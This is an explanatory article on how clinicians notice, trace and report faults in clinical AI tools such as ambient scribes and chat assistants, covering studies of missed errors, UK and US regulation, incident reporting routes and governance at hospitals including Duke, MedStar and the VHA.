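# How clinicians learn to report faults and concerns about clinical AI tools

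## Clinical AI tools and how hospitals report safety problems

Clinical AI tools are programs that use machine learning to inform, document or carry out part of patient care. They draft consultation notes, answer clinicians' questions, mark suspicious areas on scans and warn that a patient may be getting worse. The clinician using a tool is often the first person able to notice when it goes wrong. Hospitals usually rely on reporting systems that predate AI to learn about these problems.

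### Four kinds of tool and how they fail

An ambient scribe records a consultation, turns the speech into text and drafts a note or letter for the clinician to check. Its typical fault is an omission. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, described the group's own scribe evaluations in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). The evaluations found several errors in each patient encounter, including important information missing from the draft and information that did not belong there. Ratwani was speaking at a public event and did not break the errors down by severity, so it is unclear how many could hurt someone. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that the software can also mistake something a patient mentioned hypothetically for a confirmed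 diagnosis.

Chat assistants answer typed questions, summarise research or draft replies to patients' messages. They run on large language models, which generate fluent text whether or not it is true. Their typical fault is a hallucination, an unsupported claim stated as fact, such as a drug interaction that does not exist.

Image-reading tools analyse X-rays, scans or pathology slides, highlight possible abnormalities and sometimes grade them. They can miss a tumour or mark healthy tissue as abnormal. Risk-alert tools use the patient's record and vital signs. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, includes the example of software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff when a patient deteriorates. Such a tool can raise false alarms, or fail to alert staff when a patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening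 reaction to infection. Missed alerts are harder to spot than false alarms because nothing appears on the screen.

### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use at work, 81% reported awareness or use of AI in their practice, with 72% using at least one application and 9% unsure which ones their practice offered. The share using at least one application was 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

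Physicians most often used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, with 39% doing so, three times the 2024 share. Thirty percent used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The average physician reported 2.3 uses, up from 1.1 in 2023.

Some of that growth may reflect physicians getting better at recognizing AI, a possibility the association acknowledges. The association also added two applications to its list in 2026. The 9% who were unsure matter for safety reporting because a physician who does not know that a tool is present is unlikely to be able to trace an error to it. A designated feedback channel was among physicians' top requirements for adopting AI tools.

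### What happens to an incident report

An incident reporting system is the software in which a healthcare organisation's staff record harm, near misses and hazards. For example, a nurse who finds that a patient received the wrong dose opens a form and describes what happened, where and when. A reviewer, often a manager or a member of the patient safety team, grades the harm and decides how thoroughly to investigate. This may range from a few minutes' reading for a minor event to a full inquiry for a serious one. If the reviewer finds a cause that the hospital can remove, someone changes a procedure, a setting or a piece of equipment. The nurse may or may not be told the outcome.

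In England, most hospital staff report safety events through their own organisation's system, which passes the records to a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). General practices, pharmacies and other small organisations without a local system report directly to LFPSE, as NHS England's *Record a patient safety event* explains. LFPSE records more than 2.5 million events a year, according to Community Pharmacy Kensington, Chelsea and Westminster's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*. NHS England does not investigate or reply to individual reports made on its national forms. It uses them to look for patterns, so a clinician who wants an investigation or a reply has to get it locally.

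AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events*, a primer on the patient safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists what an effective system needs:

- a supportive environment that protects the privacy of staff who report
- reports from a broad range of personnel
- prompt circulation of summaries of what people have reported
- a structured way to review reports and draw up action plans

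The primer also classes voluntary reporting as passive surveillance. The hospital learns only what someone chooses to file, whereas with an active method, such as reading a sample of charts, it looks for errors itself. Report counts are therefore a poor measure of how often things go wrong. A commentary on the same site, AHRQ PSNet's *Incident Reporting*, argues that safety specialists have put too much weight on raising the number of reports, which could never plausibly match the true number of events. It recommends paying more attention to acting on reports and telling staff the result.

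### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have harmed a patient but was caught or did no harm. For example, an AI scribe might draft "no known allergies" for a patient who has just described a penicillin reaction, and the doctor might correct the line before saving the note. Hospitals collect reports of near misses because the same cause could harm a patient next time, perhaps because a doctor in more of a hurry misses the error. In a handbook chapter on error reporting, Wolf and Hughes argue that even seemingly trivial errors are worth recording because they can help an organisation strengthen its processes of care.

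Definitions of a reportable problem vary. The Florida Hospital Association's *Common Formats* describes US reporting specifications with three categories. An incident reached the patient, with or without harm; a near miss did not reach the patient; an unsafe condition is a hazard that need not involve an event. An AI scribe that regularly garbles drug names would be an unsafe condition even before anyone identified an affected patient. English guidance is simpler. NHS North East London's *LFPSE Introductory Guide* (2025) encourages all healthcare staff to record any event in which a patient was harmed or could have been. According to the website Happy Healthy Lives, NHS policy on grading harm advises staff to record when in doubt.

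The safety benefit of collecting near-miss reports is less certain than the advice suggests. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, Woodier reviewed 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other safety-critical industries. Healthcare organisations focused on incidents and gave near misses limited attention, and Woodier found no evidence that learning from near misses had led to improvements. Weak follow-up may explain this more than any lack of value in the reports, since Woodier also concludes that healthcare has yet to establish effective processes for managing near misses. The question is relevant to AI tools because when a clinician corrects a fault in a draft, there is no patient injury to prompt an inquiry.

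### Medical devices and other software

Only some clinical AI tools are legally medical devices. This status determines which legal duties the company behind a tool has and whether a device regulator oversees the tool.

In Britain, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) determines from the manufacturer's instructions, labelling and promotional material. The MHRA's guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, gives nine examples. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review is not a device, nor is one that drafts a discharge letter from existing records. Adding a feature that suggests diagnoses makes such a product a device, even if an on-screen disclaimer denies any diagnostic purpose. Marketing alone can also make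 a product a device, as in the example of a plain summarising scribe whose maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

This settled a point on which earlier advice had leaned the other way. In April 2025 NHS England had told hospitals that products which summarise were likely to qualify as devices, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), reads the new guidance as clarifying how the MHRA already applied the rules. Either way, staff who learned the 2025 advice may now be wrong about which products count as devices. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them, and that a summary which informs a diagnosis is hard to tell from decision support.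 The objection has force, because a summary that omits an allergy is equally dangerous whether or not the product is classed as a device.

US law sets four conditions for decision-support software to fall outside the definition of a device, and the software must meet all of them. As the FDA interprets them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result, a written report or a clinical guideline.
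3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not direct the decision.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Tools that read medical images fail the first condition. A sepsis alarm fails the third or the fourth, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision and leaves little time to check the reasoning. A chat assistant that matches a patient's details to published guidelines and shows its sources may fall outside the definition, but one that interprets a heart tracing would fall within it.

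Since June 2025, strengthened British rules have required makers of medical devices to run a post-market surveillance system and to report and investigate serious incidents, as MHRA's *Summary* (2025) sets out. Device law does not require this of companies that make plain transcription scribes, although suppliers of any digital product to the NHS in England must meet a separate clinical safety standard. A clinician usually cannot tell from the screen which rules apply. One product may combine device and non-device functions, and a new feature can turn a plain scribe into a device.

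### Who is responsible for what

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, makes clinicians who use an AI scribe responsible for reviewing and approving its output before anyone relies on it. That is a lot to expect of one reader, since clinicians miss many errors in AI drafts.

Under the same letter, the hospital must deploy the tool safely, train staff, monitor risks and make sure that incident reporting arrangements are "clear and understood". NHS England also expects the hospital to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The vendor must design out foreseeable risks, supply evidence of safety and, if the tool is a medical device, carry out post-market surveillance. The device regulator oversees the vendor. The Care Quality Commission oversees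 hospitals in England, and its inspectors may check whether a provider has a proper process for reporting problems with new technology.

Legal liability does not follow this division exactly. NHS England warns that a hospital may remain liable for claims arising from an AI product, because it cannot delegate its duty of care to the patient. In the United States, vendors of electronic health records typically write contracts that leave liability with the provider, and Ratwani sees the same happening with AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's account of the public event. In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the British government, proposed a shared-responsibility model instead. The model, described in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, would use contracts to set out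 each side's risk controls, partly so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after a tool goes live. These are only recommendations, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the official page for the commission's report, says the government will respond separately.

### Why clinicians' reports matter for AI

Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's AI evaluation and governance programme, said at the event Healthcare Innovation covered that an AI error can recur across many patients before anyone recognises it, and that patterns are easy to miss when nobody has linked the incidents to AI. For example, a tired doctor may leave a drug out of one note, but an AI scribe prone to the same error can repeat it for every clinician who uses it.

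Suppose an AI scribe drops an important detail from one note in 500. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would encounter the fault about once in five working weeks and would probably take it for a fluke. A hospital that produces 5,000 notes a day would have about ten of these faults every day. Someone who reads reports from all the users might see a pattern that no single user can.

The other reason is that a vendor can change the model behind a tool overnight, so tests the hospital ran before purchase may no longer describe the tool clinicians are using. According to HTN, the National Commission noted that AI products may change rapidly and perform differently from one setting to another. The people using the tool right after an update may be the first to notice that it behaves differently.

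England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* cites indications that routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

A report about a fault leads to change only if it gets through six steps:

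1. **Noticed.** Someone sees that an output is wrong, or that something is missing.
2. **Attributed.** That person recognises that the AI tool contributed, and does not put the error down to a colleague or a typing slip.
3. **Judged reportable.** The person decides that the fault is worth a report, even if it did no harm and took seconds to correct.
4. **Sent by a known route.** The person knows a channel that accepts AI faults, and uses it.
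5. **Reviewed.** Someone with enough knowledge of the tool reads the report and works out what went wrong.
6. **Acted on.** Someone with the authority to do so changes the tool, its settings or the way staff use it, or withdraws it.

A broader concern, such as a worry about rushed testing, need not be based on any single fault and can enter at the third step. Because losses compound, if four in five faults got through each step, only about a quarter would get through all six.

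## Noticing a fault and tracing it to the AI tool

Before filing a report about an AI tool, a clinician judges that something is wrong, that the tool contributed, and that the problem is worth reporting. Because nobody else sees these judgements, a hospital that receives no reports cannot tell whether its tool works well or its staff are missing the errors. Several experiments have measured how often clinicians notice errors. Evidence on how they trace errors to the tool and decide what to report is more limited, and comes mostly from interviews, a small survey and official guidance.

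### How often clinicians miss errors

At a public event that Healthcare Innovation covered, Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health said that 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message. The figure appears to come from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025, and it matches the study's worst result, not its average.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether each physician corrected them before "sending" the replies. For each error, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to fix it. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only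 one fixed all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the number who missed each error ranged from 13 to 15, and 15 out of 20 is Ratwani's 75%.

Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates. That is seven to nine physicians out of 20, so between four and eight must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that someone checked it properly. Of the same physicians, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

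The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. In practice, a physician may spot an error more easily because they know the patient, or miss it because they are in more of a hurry. Experiments with other tasks have also found high miss rates. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

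Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. A trial published in April 2026 tested this in 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound advice and the other group advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. Accuracy was 90% in the group with sound advice and 76% in the group with flawed advice, according to Ashoo. About 30% of participants never consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the 14-point gap. The trial shows that trained physicians remain susceptible, but it cannot establish Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference, because every participant had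 taken the course.

Experience only partly helps clinicians notice an AI tool's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI and chose how often it erred, so these figures do not predict how often radiologists would miss errors by a real product.

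GPT-4o is an old model and newer tools may make fewer errors, but nothing in these experiments suggests that clinicians will catch a larger share of the errors that remain.

### Which errors get past review

A trial in a paediatric emergency department suggests that clinicians catch some kinds of error far more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, in which researchers randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an AI model running on site. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

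Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. Clinicians may notice an invented statement because they don't remember it, whereas a wrong expansion appears where they expect to find something and usually reads smoothly.

Some errors in expanding abbreviations are obvious. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation in African primary care, one response expanded "FGC", meaning fair general condition, to "female genital circumcision". Most clinicians would notice that, but they could more easily miss a plausible error, such as an abbreviation expanded to a similar diagnosis.

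In the discharge trial, reviewers found no discrepancy with serious consequences in any of the 117 final records that went to physicians, so many of the missed errors were probably minor. But 58 AI-drafted records are too few to rule out rare serious errors. Even if about 5% of such records contained one, reviewers could plausibly have found none. The trial also took place in a single centre and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

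An omission leaves no wrong text in the draft, so to notice that an AI scribe has left out a symptom, the doctor must remember the conversation or compare the draft with a recording or transcript. Official guidance gives little help with this. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official English-language documents that bear on AI scribes, including guidance from health services, privacy commissioners and device regulators. The documents make the clinician responsible for the note's accuracy, but the review standards Atiku examined do not specify what the clinician should compare the draft with. Few of the documents specifically about scribes state how long a careful check should take.

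The faults that clinicians are supposed to catch vary widely. Australian guidance warns of scribes that leave out treatment steps or confuse "medication" with "mediation", and a Welsh health board warns of "does" becoming "does not". Atiku also cites a testing report from south-west England, in which testers found errors in summaries from every product they tried. Accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software, so a doctor who has learned one version's typical errors may look for the wrong ones in the next.

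Ashoo divides checking a chat assistant's answer into three tasks. The clinician must confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the claim, that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. Following a citation is quick, but checking the conclusion can mean redoing most of the work the assistant was supposed to save. A clinician who has found every citation in order may reasonably feel that the answer is reliable.

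### Tracing an error to the tool

Ratwani warned that frontline staff who notice a safety problem caused by AI may blame it on "something completely different". He therefore called MedStar's own arrangement, which relies on staff to indicate a possible AI safety issue in the incident reporting system, "a weak solution".

Suppose a pharmacist finds the wrong dose in a discharge letter. The letter carries a doctor's signature, and the pharmacist never saw the AI draft, so the obvious explanation is that the doctor made a mistake. When a sepsis alert fails to appear, the fault is even harder to trace because the delay in treatment looks like slow work by the ward. Nicoleta Economou of Duke Health said at the same event that many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system.

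Some doctors do not know that they are using AI. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, commissioned interviews with 17 doctors between August and October 2024. Its summary of the findings, *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*, reports that some did not know whether their software counted as AI. All 17 had taken part in an earlier survey on AI, and all but one still used it in their practice, so doctors with less interest in the subject may well be less sure. The interviews are two years old, but the unsure physicians in the American Medical Association's early-2026 survey suggest the problem persists.

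How a tool is introduced probably also affects whether doctors trace a fault to it. The GMC found that doctors who used generative AI had generally sought it out themselves, whereas employers often introduced diagnostic and decision-support systems. A doctor who starts an AI scribe at the beginning of each consultation is unlikely to forget it is there, but a risk score that the hospital has added to the patient record may look like any other number on the screen.

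The interviewees felt confident they could manage the risks of AI in their practice, but nobody tested whether they could, and the experiments on missed errors are a reason to doubt it.

Safety specialists are uncertain as well. ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. It asked whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading:

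| Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31% | 38 |
| No | 34% | 42 |
| Unsure | 35% | 43 |

Nine percent of respondents, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Respondents encountered ambient scribes most often (37%), followed by chat assistants and decision support in electronic records (31% each).

The survey was too small to show how often AI tools err, and most respondents were managers, who may hear about errors second-hand or not at all. The "unsure" answers are more informative, because more than a third of respondents could not say whether they had come across a faulty AI output, even though finding out about safety problems is part of their job. ECRI does not break down their reasons. Some may have seen an odd result that they could not verify, and others may not have known whether AI had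 produced it.

Labels would make it easier to trace faults to the AI tool. Under guidance in the Canadian province of Manitoba, which Atiku cites, clinicians should mark notes with words such as "Generated by" and the name of the scribe. The pharmacist in the example would then know that AI helped produce the letter. Someone would still need the original draft, and perhaps the transcript or recording, to establish whether the AI or the doctor introduced the wrong dose.

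Those materials may no longer exist. Under NHS Scotland's guidance, patient data from clinical sessions should be "automatically deleted" unless there is a legal or operational need to keep it, and Manitoba tells adopters to set retention to 30 days. This protects privacy, because a voice recording can identify a patient. But if an error surfaces at a follow-up appointment three months later, the evidence connecting it to the tool may have been deleted.

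A clinician does not have to establish that an AI tool caused a fault before reporting it. ECRI asks for reports of any incident in which an AI tool "may have contributed" to an error, and the MHRA asks for reports of suspected inaccuracies. Whoever reviews the report is responsible for working out the cause, and a clinician who waits for proof may never be able to report.

### Whether a corrected draft is worth reporting

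Many of the AI faults that clinicians notice are in drafts, and they correct them in seconds. Whether they should also report these faults is disputed. According to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, in 2025 the regulator strongly encouraged GPs and other health professionals to report all suspected adverse incidents, including suspected inaccuracies, through Yellow Card, its national reporting scheme.

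A GP commenting below the article found this odd. The GP assumed that an AI note is a first draft for the doctor to read over, and asked why a doctor should report an error in it when they would not report one they spotted in a handwritten draft.

The likely number of reports strengthens the objection. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025) examined 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning that they could affect a patient's care, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If each note has 20 sentences, a doctor with 20 notes a day would receive about six hallucinated sentences daily, two or three of them significant. A hospital producing 5,000 notes a day would have nearly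 1,500 hallucinated sentences daily. If five such hospitals reported every one, they would send in more events a year than England's national service now records for all of healthcare.

The rates come from 18 experimental configurations, and current products may have lower ones. Even if the rates were ten times lower, each doctor would still get about three hallucinated sentences in a five-day week, not counting omissions. Few doctors would fill in a form for each one, and most hospitals could not read all the forms if they did.

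It is also unclear which errors the MHRA wanted reported. It defines an adverse incident as one that "caused (or almost caused) an injury to someone", or that affected a person's treatment or diagnosis. A missing penicillin allergy that the doctor restores just before signing arguably meets that definition, while a misspelt word that the doctor corrects does not. Yet the MHRA's practical examples include "imprecise results", with no mention of harm, and its request covered all suspected inaccuracies. The request also predates the July 2026 guidance, which took scribes that only summarise out of device law.

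The best reply to the GP is that an AI tool, unlike a doctor, can repeat the same error for everyone who uses it. The experiments on missed errors strengthen this reply. In the patient-message simulation, about two or three physicians sent on a given error for every one who fixed it, and in the discharge trial, clinicians let through nearly three wrong expansions for each one they caught. A doctor who corrects a fault in a draft therefore has some reason to think colleagues have signed notes containing the same fault. Those colleagues cannot report a fault they did not notice, so the hospital depends on the doctor who noticed it to report it.

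This reply supports reporting a corrected fault that keeps coming back or that could have harmed a patient had the doctor missed it, but a misspelling that appears once can go unreported without much loss. ECRI asks for reports of suspected errors that someone "caught beforehand" as well as those that reached a patient, which fits the case for reporting near misses.

Software could count many of the minor corrections. Yesil argues that hospitals should compare unedited AI drafts with the final records. This would show what doctors changed without requiring anyone to fill in a form. A hospital could see, for example, that its doctors had corrected the same drug name 40 times in a week. But an error that every doctor missed would appear in both versions, so finding it requires a check against the recording or the patient's chart.

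Official guidance seldom sets a threshold for reporting a fault. The thirteen documents in Atiku's analysis that deal directly with AI scribes rarely specify when an omission, a hallucination, a reversed negative or a pattern of repeated corrections becomes a reportable incident or near miss. A checklist from Ontario's privacy commissioner, for instance, calls for "reporting and notification mechanisms", but this does not tell a doctor which faults to report. The guidance also does not consistently set an error rate at which a hospital should escalate the matter.

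Atiku coded the documents alone and stopped searching on 10 May 2026. The analysis also left out advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, and individual hospitals may have set their own thresholds. But the AI and Digital Healthcare Group, based at Birmingham's university and its hospitals, had described the same gap in written evidence to an earlier parliamentary inquiry. It said there was little understanding of what counts as an adverse event with an AI medical device or when to report one. It called for training on errors and adverse events for everyone who uses these devices, including patients.

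## Reporting routes inside the hospital

Suppose a hospital doctor tells a patient to take 15 mg of prednisolone a day. The ambient scribe transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and drafts a clinic letter with a dose of 50 mg. The doctor signs it. Two days later a pharmacist queries the dose, and the doctor corrects the letter before the patient takes any tablets. This is a near miss, and both the pharmacist and the doctor have good reason to report it.

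Clinicians may be able to report a problem through the incident reporting system or to the IT help desk, an AI governance team or, in England, a clinical safety officer. The people who receive these reports have different knowledge, so the choice of route affects whether anyone connects, for example, a wrong dose with an AI scribe.

### The incident reporting system

On a typical incident form, the reporter chooses a category, and the obvious one for the prednisolone letter is medication. The report then goes to a manager in the clinic or pharmacy, and perhaps to a specialist in medication safety. These reviewers know prescribing well but may know little about the scribe. They could reasonably conclude that the doctor signed a letter carelessly, remind everyone to check doses and close the case, while the scribe kept transcribing "fifteen" incorrectly in other clinics.

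The pharmacist could mention the scribe in the free-text box. But someone searching for AI-related reports would find this one only by guessing the words the pharmacist used, which might be the product's brand name or "the dictation software".

A better form would have fields for the AI tool. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) proposes a dozen items for an AI incident report. Most of them appear below, filled in for the prednisolone letter.

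| Item | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Name of the scribe, and the version running at the time of the appointment | Reporter names the tool; IT looks up the version |
| Setting and use | Clinic letter after a follow-up appointment | Reporter |
| Input | Doctor said "fifteen milligrams" | Doctor, or the recording if it still exists |
| Output | "Prednisolone 50 mg daily" | The original AI draft |
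| User's response | Doctor signed without noticing | Doctor |
| Action taken | Pharmacist queried the dose; doctor corrected the letter | Pharmacist and doctor |
| Severity | No harm, but a potentially harmful overdose | Reporter, then reviewer |
| Recurrence | Other letters with the same error | Reviewer |

The proposal also includes the number of times people used the tool, so that a hospital can work out a rate. Three wrong doses in 200 letters would be much more worrying than three in 200,000.

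Sebin and Karaman Sebin have not tested their template in practice, and few clinicians would complete a dozen fields for a near miss. The reporter needs to supply only the tool's name, the time, what the draft said, what it should have said and what they did about the error. A reviewer can find the rest. Saving the original draft and any recording is urgent, because the hospital may delete them within weeks.

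### The IT help desk

The doctor might instead call the IT help desk, because the scribe is software, and receive a ticket number. Help desks generally rank tickets by how many people cannot work, so a crash that stops the scribe in every clinic goes to the front of the queue, while a single wrong dose written by a working scribe looks like a minor complaint.

IT staff can often find out what the safety team cannot, such as which version was running and whether someone had recently changed a setting. But a technician who cannot reproduce the error may close the ticket without anyone considering the risk to patients. Tickets and incident reports also tend to be stored in separate software, so six tickets about wrong doses and three medication incidents could all concern the same fault without anyone seeing them together.

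A hospital could reduce this problem at little cost by having help desk staff ask everyone who calls about a clinical AI tool whether the fault affected a patient or could have done, and send the safety team a copy of the report if the answer is yes. A feedback button inside the scribe could do the same, since it may currently send the doctor's comment to the vendor without the hospital seeing it.

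### The clinical safety officer and the hazard log

In England, the standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health IT to manage its clinical risks. They must keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in this work. As Atiku describes, NHS England's 2025 guidance on scribes applied these requirements to hospitals adopting the tools. It also called for a monitoring framework and a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

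A hazard log lists what could go wrong, why, how serious and how likely it is, and what the hospital is doing to prevent it. An entry for a scribe might read:

- **Hazard:** the letter contains the wrong dose.
- **Cause:** the software confuses numbers that sound alike.
- **Possible effect:** the patient takes too much or too little of a drug.
- **Control:** the doctor checks the draft before signing.
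- **Owner:** the clinical lead for outpatient letters.

The prednisolone letter is relevant to this entry because the doctor was supposed to check the draft, and that control failed. The safety officer should reconsider how likely the hazard is and whether a doctor's check is enough. The hospital might have the software highlight every dose, or require doctors to enter doses by hand. If the risk remains too high, the hospital can suspend the tool.

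This probably makes the safety officer the best-placed person in an English hospital to receive the report, but the report may not reach them. Frontline staff may never have heard of the role, and the officer will not see an incident that a colleague has filed under medication unless someone forwards it. A hospital can also treat the log as paperwork for the launch and stop updating it, even though the software keeps changing. Atiku similarly criticises official guidance for setting out how organisations should approve a scribe in much more detail than how they should support a clinician who finds an error in a particular note.

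A doctor who uses an AI scribe the hospital has not approved may have no hazard log to report faults against. According to a testing report from south-west England, which Atiku cites, liability for a non-compliant product falls on the organisation or the individual user. The doctor therefore has a reason not to report a fault, because doing so means admitting to using the product.

### AI governance teams, Duke and MedStar

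Some hospitals have a committee that approves AI tools and monitors them after launch. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a US surgical society, recommends that every institution have one that includes AI specialists, clinicians and patients. A committee that meets monthly is too slow to be the first contact for an urgent fault, so it needs an inbox or a named person who can act between meetings. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a survey of staff at one Romanian centre, recommends a named clinical owner for each AI system and a clear way to escalate suspected errors. The survey did not test whether these arrangements work.

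Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, connects its AI team to its ordinary safety system, as Nicoleta Economou described at the event that Healthcare Innovation covered in March 2026. Duke's AI oversight policy specifies which reporting process staff should use. For safety problems, Duke was adding a flag to the existing incident system so that staff could indicate that AI or another algorithm was involved. Other problems go to a separate issues inbox, which the AI governance team reads.

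In Duke's system, the pharmacist would report the prednisolone letter as a medication incident and tick the AI flag. A clinical reviewer who understands AI could then join the review. These reviewers investigate the cause with the people responsible for the tool but reach their own conclusion. Their independence matters because the team that introduced a scribe may be inclined to blame the doctor who signed the letter. A complaint that the scribe puts headings in the wrong order would go to the inbox instead.

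The arrangement spares staff from learning a new system for safety events and sends the report to someone who can understand it. But it depends on the flag, and if the pharmacist does not know that a scribe wrote the letter, the flag stays blank and the report may follow the ordinary medication route. Economou said that the specialist reviewers take part in "some" reviews, but did not explain how Duke selects them or give figures on how many faults the flag or the inbox had uncovered.

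Duke Health says its oversight committee keeps a registry of algorithms. If such a registry records where each tool is in use, a reviewer can check whether an AI scribe was running in the clinic that produced a faulty letter, even when the reporter did not mention one. Reviewers could also examine a sample of unflagged medication and documentation incidents for signs of AI involvement.

MedStar Health also lets staff indicate a possible AI problem in its incident system. Raj Ratwani calls this "a weak solution," a judgment that reflects his field, human factors, which studies how people's attention and the design of their equipment lead to errors. Safety specialists generally consider measures that rely on people's attention or memory weaker than changes to the equipment. An AI flag relies on staff noticing the fault and remembering to suspect the tool.

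Ratwani still defended having the flag as an immediate precaution. In the longer term, MedStar plans to test its AI tools repeatedly, much as US hospitals test their prescribing software with an evaluation tool from the nonprofit Leapfrog. In the Leapfrog test, staff enter dangerous orders for fictional patients and see whether the software warns them. To test a scribe in a similar way, staff could play it recorded consultations containing "fifteen" and "fifty" and compare its drafts with the correct doses. This would find the prednisolone fault without anyone having to notice it in a real letter. But a test covers only the errors its designers thought of, so the hospital would still need reports from staff.

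Duke manages more than 100 algorithms through a dedicated programme, but not every hospital can do the same. Duke-Margolis' white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems*, co-written by Economou, warns of an "AI divide" between well-resourced organisations and the rest. A small hospital could at least add an AI question to its incident form and name one person to read the answers.

### The Veterans Health Administration

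The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, did not even have a question about AI on its incident form when its staff began using chat assistants in patient care. The inspector general of its parent department, Veterans Affairs (VA), started a review in October 2025.

VA offered staff two general-purpose chat tools for use with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical details with an instruction, or prompt, and can copy the result into the patient's record. VA could not measure how often this happened. The inspector general's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), therefore examined an app where staff shared prompts. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting notes and 17 for summarising care.

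VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum issued on 15 January, warned that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspector general considered this finding urgent enough to publish before the review was complete. The acting head of VHA's National AI Institute, which had three staff, and VA's chief AI officer drove the generative AI work through an informal collaboration. Their teams had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chat tools.

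According to the final report, published on 11 June, the system that VHA staff share with the military for recording errors and near misses had no AI category. In 2025 the patient safety centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, its military partner, to add AI to the list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. The centre's AI lead had managed only one meeting with VHA's digital health office about AI.

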